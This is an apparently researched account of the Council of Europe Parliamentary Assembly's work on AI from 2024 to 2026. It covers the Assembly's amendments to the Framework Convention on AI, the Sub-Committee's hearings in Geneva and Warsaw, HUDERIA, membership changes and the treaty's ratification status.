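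Kleijssen, the Council of Europe official whom the Sub-Committee had wanted to hear in 2019, had since left the organisation. He had pushed for a stronger text and thought the result was weaker than what CAHAI had prepared. But he thought the Conference of the Parties could partly make up for this, as similar committees had done for the conventions on data protection and cybercrime.

The governments' argument is reasonable for states outside Europe, because a stricter treaty would have protected nobody in a country that refused to join. It is much weaker for the Council of Europe's own members. The European Convention on Human Rights already requires them to protect people from abuses by private companies, so differences between legal systems give them little reason to choose the looser option.

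### The Assembly's opinion and its eleven amendments

The Committee of Ministers needed the Assembly's opinion before it could adopt the treaty, and asked for it on 20 March 2024. The Legal Affairs Committee had chosen Ævarsdóttir as rapporteur on 4 March, provided that the CAI finished its draft. It approved her text unanimously on 16 April. The Assembly approved it two days later by 66 votes to none, with no abstentions, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*.

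In Opinion 303, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the Assembly welcomed the first international treaty on AI but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally, which it called "a significant loophole". The Assembly urged every member state to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies in full, and asked the Conference of the Parties to review what each state did. It proposed no amendment on this point because Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to expect governments to reopen their compromise.

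It did propose eleven other amendments. The reasons below are Ævarsdóttir's.

| Amendment | Reason | Treaty as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Let states restrict the treaty for national security or defence only where necessary and lawful | Human-rights law already limits security measures | States need not apply the treaty to national security |
| Delete the separate exclusion of national defence | Human-rights treaties also cover military activities | Exclusion kept |
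| Name "free and fair elections" among the democratic processes to protect | AI may threaten elections | No mention in the article |
| Add an article on health and the environment | AI affects health care and uses energy and natural resources | No such article; a mention in the preamble |
| Refer to courts or judicial review in the rule on complaints | Human-rights law sometimes requires access to a court | "Competent authorities" only |
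| Add human review to the procedural safeguards | Humans must remain responsible for decisions | No mention in the article |
| Add the environment to risk assessments | The preamble already recognises environmental risks | No mention in the article |
| Require mechanisms to ban, suspend or limit uses incompatible with human rights | The draft left too much to each state | States must "assess the need" for such measures |
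| Protect whistleblowers | They can expose breaches of the law | No provision |
| List the powers of national oversight bodies, such as investigating and acting on complaints | They need these powers to check compliance | "Necessary powers", with no list |
| Involve national parliaments and the Assembly in following up the treaty | The treaty is partly about democracy | No provision |

Governments adopted none of the eleven amendments. The explanatory report mentions elections, human review and the environment, but those passages were already in the draft before the Assembly voted. For the amendment on courts, the Assembly had offered to accept a mention in the explanatory report instead, but the final commentary on complaints still refers to oversight bodies, not courts.

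At least four of the amendments would have restored provisions that governments had removed or weakened during the negotiations: those on health and the environment, human review, whistleblowers and bans. The Assembly voted only 29 days before the treaty was adopted, so states were unlikely to reopen questions they had just settled.

The records of the Sub-Committee's creation did not include a specific task for it. In the opinion, the Assembly also invited the Sub-Committee to raise awareness of the treaty and encourage states to join, including member states, observer states and the Assembly's "partners for democracy". The Assembly gives this status to some parliaments outside the organisation.

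### The Assembly's influence on the treaty

Cottier later described the Assembly as a driving force behind the treaty. The dates give this some support, because the Assembly called for a treaty in October 2020, seven months before the ministers decided in favour of a legal framework. The explanatory report lists the Assembly's October 2020 texts among the documents taken into account during the negotiations, alongside work by the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the EU.

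Governments had already ordered their feasibility study for the treaty in May 2019. Most of the Assembly's five principles appear in the treaty, but that is weak evidence of influence, because many organisations already shared them. The Assembly lost on the questions where it disagreed with the negotiating governments, above all private companies and national security. It is fairer to call the Assembly an early and persistent supporter of a treaty whose pace and content governments decided.

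The Sub-Committee's clearest connection with the negotiations is Ævarsdóttir, who followed them both while she was its chair and afterwards, and attended several CAI plenaries on the Assembly's behalf. She sent the CAI comments and drafting proposals. The CAI has not published them, so it is impossible to tell whether any of her wording is in the treaty.

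## Hearings in Geneva and Warsaw and the change of leadership, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 the Assembly asked the Sub-Committee to promote the Framework Convention, which opened for signature on 5 September. The Sub-Committee met in Strasbourg on 3 October. It then held its two fullest known sets of hearings, the first in Geneva on 18 and 19 November 2024, at the invitation of the Swiss delegation to the Assembly, and the second in Warsaw on 13 and 14 October 2025. Cottier was chair when each set began.

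In Geneva he said that the Assembly and the Sub-Committee "were ready and willing to raise awareness of the Convention", according to PACE's *AI must serve humanity in a fair and ethical manner* (2024). The members also visited CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, to learn how it uses AI.

The official records, PACE's *Carnet de bord de la réunion tenue à Genève (Suisse)* (2024) and PACE's *Synopsis of the meeting held in Warsaw on 13 and 14 October* (2025), list the sessions and speakers, which shows whom the members wanted to hear, but they do not report what anyone said. The Sub-Committee's minutes are confidential unless it releases them. In Geneva it released the minutes of the October meeting in Strasbourg, but there is no record that it released those of the Geneva or Warsaw meetings.

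### The treaty and HUDERIA

Mario Hernández Ramos spoke about the treaty at both meetings. He is a professor of constitutional law at the Complutense University of Madrid and had taken over from Schneider as chair of the CAI. The Geneva meeting was about how to persuade states to sign and ratify the treaty. The other speakers there were Angela Müller, who runs the Swiss branch of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, and Sabine Süsstrunk of EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne. Officials from the United Nations' human rights office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO took part in a separate hearing on the UN's role in governing AI.

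By the time of the Warsaw meeting, sixteen states and the EU had signed, and the hearing was about carrying the treaty out. The treaty tells states to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, but leaves the method to them. The CAI developed HUDERIA as a method they could use, and it has four parts:

1. **Risk analysis in context.** The organisation describes the system, its purpose and the place where it will operate, and decides how thorough the assessment needs to be.
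2. **Stakeholder engagement.** It works out whom the system may affect and consults them.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** It estimates how likely each harm is, how serious it would be, how many people it would reach and whether anyone could undo it.
4. **Mitigation plan.** It decides how to prevent or reduce the harms and how people can obtain a remedy.

The organisation repeats the process when the system or its surroundings change. For example, a town that wants software to flag suspicious housing-benefit claims would consult claimants and estimate how often the software might flag honest claims. The town might then require an official to check every case before stopping a payment.

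HUDERIA is voluntary guidance, so a state that ratifies the treaty can use another method. Morgan Briggs and Marek Chochowski joined Hernández Ramos as speakers in Warsaw. Briggs came from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre that helped to develop HUDERIA. Chochowski worked for Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights, an ombudsman who handles complaints about public authorities.

A new intergovernmental committee, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), now oversees the HUDERIA method. It first met from 15 to 17 April 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). Hernández Ramos chairs it and Schneider is vice-chair. In October 2026, CDNET adopted two further components of HUDERIA, one on consulting stakeholders and one on who is responsible for what. The Council of Europe has also begun training people to use the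 method. Thirty people attended a course on health care in September, and local and regional authorities from 18 countries attended another in November.

### War, elections and hybrid threats

Both meetings included a hearing on AI in war, which the Framework Convention does not cover. In Geneva, Wen Zhou, a legal adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross, spoke alongside Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute and Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. That hearing took place nearly two years after the Assembly adopted its resolution on Cottier's weapons report.

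In Warsaw, the legal scholar Henning Lahmann of Leiden University and two Polish lawyers discussed accountability and the protection of civilians. The next day, Major General Karol Molenda, who commands Poland's military cyber force, and his officers described cyberthreats and the use of AI in the Polish armed forces. Vardanyan, the vice-chair who presided over part of the Warsaw meeting, is also the Legal Affairs Committee's rapporteur on modernising the law of armed conflict. That report could draw on the hearings, but there is no evidence yet that it will.

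The Geneva hearing covered AI's effect on democratic processes in general. Its speakers included Andrin Eichin, a Swiss communications official who chaired a Council of Europe expert group on generative AI and freedom of expression. The Warsaw hearing was about "hybrid threats", hostile acts short of open war, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Speakers there included Jakub Kalenský of the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats and Jan Kozak of a Polish institute for AI and cybersecurity. Poland's borders with Russia and Ukraine may explain the change of subject.

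### Parliaments and the Milewski report

Parliaments' own use of AI was the subject in Geneva and Warsaw most closely connected to a report by the Legal Affairs Committee. A round table in Geneva brought together two members of the Swiss parliament and Andy Richardson of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide association of parliaments. Cottier reported on the Geneva meeting to the full committee on 30 January 2025. On 5 March, the committee tabled its own motion, PACE's *Use of artificial intelligence by parliaments* (2025).

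The motion cites the Inter-Parliamentary Union's finding that almost a third of the world's parliaments use AI in their daily work. They can use it to transcribe debates, analyse large datasets and involve the public. But a system trained on biased data could contribute to discriminatory laws, and parliaments could come to depend on a few large technology companies. The committee wanted the Assembly to consider drawing up guidelines based on the best existing practice.

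The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Geneva round table helped put the subject on the committee's agenda. The motion doesn't mention the Sub-Committee, and anyone could have read the Inter-Parliamentary Union's figures. The Sub-Committee returned to the subject in Warsaw, where it heard Fotis Fitsilis, head of scientific documentation at the Greek parliament, and Ziemowit Cieślik, an official of the Sejm, Poland's lower house.

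Daniel Milewski, a Polish member of ECPA, became the committee's rapporteur. He was one of the Sub-Committee's hosts in Warsaw and was on its list of members by January 2026, when the committee agreed to release his introductory note. There is no record of a finished report, but references last two years, so he has until at least March 2027 to finish it.

### Companies and medicine

The Assembly's main complaint about the Framework Convention was its weak treatment of private companies, but only one of the three speakers at the Geneva hearing on the private sector worked for a company. Anne-Sophie Morand was a lawyer at Swisscom, a telecommunications firm in which the Swiss state holds a majority. The others were Antoine Bosselut, a computer scientist at EPFL, and Marieke Hood of GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances.

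In Warsaw the members heard Rafał Brzoska, founder and head of the parcel-locker company InPost, speak about innovation and the labour market. Nobody from a company that builds the leading general-purpose AI models was on either programme, so the members could learn how firms use AI but could not ask its main developers why the treaty's full obligations should not apply to them.

Only the Warsaw programme covered medicine. The speakers included Anna Kowalczuk of Poland's health technology assessment agency; Katarzyna Kolasa, a professor of health economics; a specialist in aesthetic medicine; and a vice-rector of a medical university. No patients' organisation spoke. A last hearing, on how AI will change the law, included Jakub Czepek, a Polish legal scholar and member of the UN's torture-prevention body.

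### Who gave evidence

Without the welcome speeches and moderators, the synopses name 18 speakers in Geneva and 22 in Warsaw.

| Background | Geneva | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Officials of governments, parliaments and international bodies | 9 | 7 |
| Academics and researchers | 2 | 12 |
| Campaign groups | 2 | 0 |
| Policy foundations | 2 | 0 |
| Companies | 1 | 1 |
| Members of parliament | 2 | 0 |
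| Other lawyers and doctors | 0 | 2 |

Hernández Ramos counts as an official here because he spoke as chair of the CAI. Both campaigners in Geneva came from AlgorithmWatch. No campaign group spoke in Warsaw, which is striking because such groups had protested in 2023 when governments excluded them from the treaty's drafting sessions.

About three-quarters of the Warsaw speakers came from Polish institutions. Local speakers are easy for a host country to supply, but they give an assembly of 46 countries a narrow range of evidence. On the Monday alone, 18 people spoke in seven sessions, so the members could not have questioned any of them for long.

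### The London conference and the 2026 election

Two months after Warsaw, on 15 and 16 December 2025, the UK Parliament hosted a parliamentary conference on AI. Hernández Ramos spoke there on ethical standards, according to the Council of Europe's *CAI Chair Participates in Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence in London* (2025). The Assembly planned to send a large delegation led by its President, Theodoros Rousopoulos. PACE's *Ad hoc committee of the Bureau to participate in the Conference* (2025) divides the places among the full committees and gives the Sub-Committee none. The delegation still included eight people from the Sub-Committee's January 2025 list, two of them as substitutes. Cottier represented the Legal Affairs Committee, and Belén Hoyo, who would soon succeed him, represented the Culture Committee.

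Cottier had won a second term in January 2025, when the members also elected Vladimir Vardanyan, an Armenian member of EPP/CD, to the vacant post of vice-chair. PACE's *Synopsis of the meeting held in Strasbourg on 27-30 January 2025* (2025) shows that they elected both by acclamation, as in every earlier election on record.

On 28 January 2026 the Sub-Committee held a vote instead, electing Hoyo, a Spanish member of EPP/CD, as chair and Ivan Račan, a Croatian member of SOC, as vice-chair. Each post probably had more than one candidate, but PACE does not name any others or give the vote counts. There cannot have been much debate, because the full committee's meeting began ten minutes after the Sub-Committee's did. Cottier and Vardanyan stayed on as ordinary members.

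Hoyo had been a member since January 2023. According to PACE's *Ms Belén HOYO (Spain, EPP/CD)*, she is an alternate on the Legal Affairs Committee, and her main committee is Culture, where she was a vice-chair until the day before she was elected the Sub-Committee's chair. With her election, each of the four main political groups had held the chair at least once.

The Legal Affairs Committee re-appointed only two sub-committees for 2026, those on human rights and on AI. It did not re-appoint the sub-committee on the Court's judgments, one of the two that existed alongside the AI sub-committee in 2019, but it approved a draft mandate for a network of parliamentarians on the same subject.

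### From empty seats to a full list

The Sub-Committee no longer has trouble finding members. It had 22 for 27 seats in January 2025 and filled all 26 a year later.

Its membership is also spread more evenly across countries. The 25 members in January 2019 came from 19 countries, including two each from Azerbaijan, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey and Ukraine. In 2026 every member came from a different country. One member per country does not seem to be a general rule, since France had three members on the committee's human rights sub-committee that month. The United Kingdom, which supplied the first chair and had just hosted the London conference, had no member on the AI sub-committee.

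The number of women rose from two in 2019 to eleven in 2026, not counting the committee chair, who is automatically a member. Only Christophe Lacroix, the Belgian who wrote the 2020 report on discrimination, was a full member on both the 2019 and 2026 lists. But 16 of the 22 members in January 2025 were still members a year later, so most of those who elected Hoyo had been members when the Sub-Committee met in Warsaw.

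### The Tallinn hearing

In January 2026 the members left it to Hoyo to call the next meeting, and there is no record of one by early December. PACE's *Communication by the Secretary General of the Parliamentary Assembly* (2026) lists the hearings held during the June session, including some by other sub-committees but none by the Sub-Committee on AI. A short business meeting might not appear in such a list, so the Sub-Committee may have met without holding a hearing.

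On 27 May 2026, members of the Assembly met at the Estonian parliament in Tallinn for a hearing on "Safeguarding human rights in the AI-driven public sector", again with Hernández Ramos as a speaker. The full Legal Affairs Committee, not the Sub-Committee, almost certainly held the hearing. The Council of Europe's *CDNET Chair participates in PACE Committee hearing on AI and human rights* (2026) calls it a committee hearing. In January the full committee had accepted an Estonian invitation to meet in Tallinn on 26 and 27 May, and its new chair, Eerik-Niiles Kross, is Estonian.

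The subject would have suited the Sub-Committee, which had discussed AI in public governance with the researcher Aleksandra Przegalińska in Warsaw. The full committee had heard the experts itself for its first AI reports in 2019, and it returned to that practice in Tallinn.

### The Assembly's AI texts of 2025 and 2026

Other committees prepared the Assembly's main AI texts of these two years. The Migration Committee was responsible for one on AI and migration in October 2025. The Political Affairs Committee prepared the most general one, Resolution 2662, PACE's *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026), which the Assembly debated on 24 June 2026. Its rapporteur was Bergamini, who also wrote the 2020 report that called for a treaty.

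In the resolution, the Assembly warned that democratic regulation was not keeping up with AI. But it did not want to demonise the technology, which could also give people better access to information and encourage public deliberation. Bergamini's committee had approved the draft unanimously on 20 May. The draft described how foreign actors use AI to interfere in European democracies, and welcomed a feasibility study for a new legal instrument against such manipulation. The Assembly also urged member states to sign the Framework Convention.

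The Warsaw hearing on hybrid threats covered many of the same topics, but there is no evidence that Bergamini used it. In January 2025 the Legal Affairs Committee called for candidates to write an opinion on her report. PACE's *Summer Session 2026* (2026) lists no such opinion, although it lists committee opinions on several other reports that week. If the committee dropped the plan, it gave up its best chance to bring the Sub-Committee's hearings into the debate.

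The Political Affairs Committee has also approved a draft resolution, with Marietta Karamanli, a French member of SOC, as rapporteur, on the future of work and the role of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, in studying it. According to PACE, the committee noted in the draft that the occupations most at risk of automation account for an average of 27% of employment in OECD countries. But it argued that technology alone does not determine whether jobs disappear, and called for retraining, talks with workers and limits on intrusive monitoring. It also wanted a named person or company to take editorial responsibility for journalism that AI has written or substantially changed.

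The Equality Committee called for stronger rules to protect women and girls from biased systems and from violence that technology makes easier. According to PACE, it warned that AI can make discrimination faster, less visible and harder to challenge. The work may go back to *Artificial intelligence and gender equality*, a May 2024 motion by Clapot (2024) that built on Lacroix's report.

Neither Bergamini nor Karamanli was on the Sub-Committee's 2025 or 2026 list. The Legal Affairs Committee produced three of the Assembly's seven AI reports in 2020, but Milewski's is the only AI report it is known to be preparing now.

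### Signatures and ratifications in December 2026

The Framework Convention has 21 signatories but is not yet in force. Ten signed on the first day, in September 2024, and eleven more have followed, most recently Albania on 15 June 2026. Only the European Union has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs four more ratifications to enter into force, and because the European Union is not a member state of the Council of Europe, at least three of them must come from member states.

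The Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists fifteen of the 46 member states as signatories. None of the 27 EU countries has signed in its own name, although the EU has joined as a body. Of the other 19 members, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not signed. The remaining signatories are five non-member countries, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The Sub-Committee's more urgent task is therefore to persuade parliaments in the fifteen countries to ratify, rather than to find more signatories.

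The Sub-Committee's own influence so far is hard to detect. There is no evidence that it affected the decisions of Switzerland, which signed the Framework Convention on AI four months after the Geneva meeting, or Armenia, Vardanyan's country, which signed in January 2026.

Three signatories have declared how they will treat private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them in full, as the Assembly had urged. The EU will do so through its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems on the EU market. Ukraine chose the looser option of taking "other appropriate measures".
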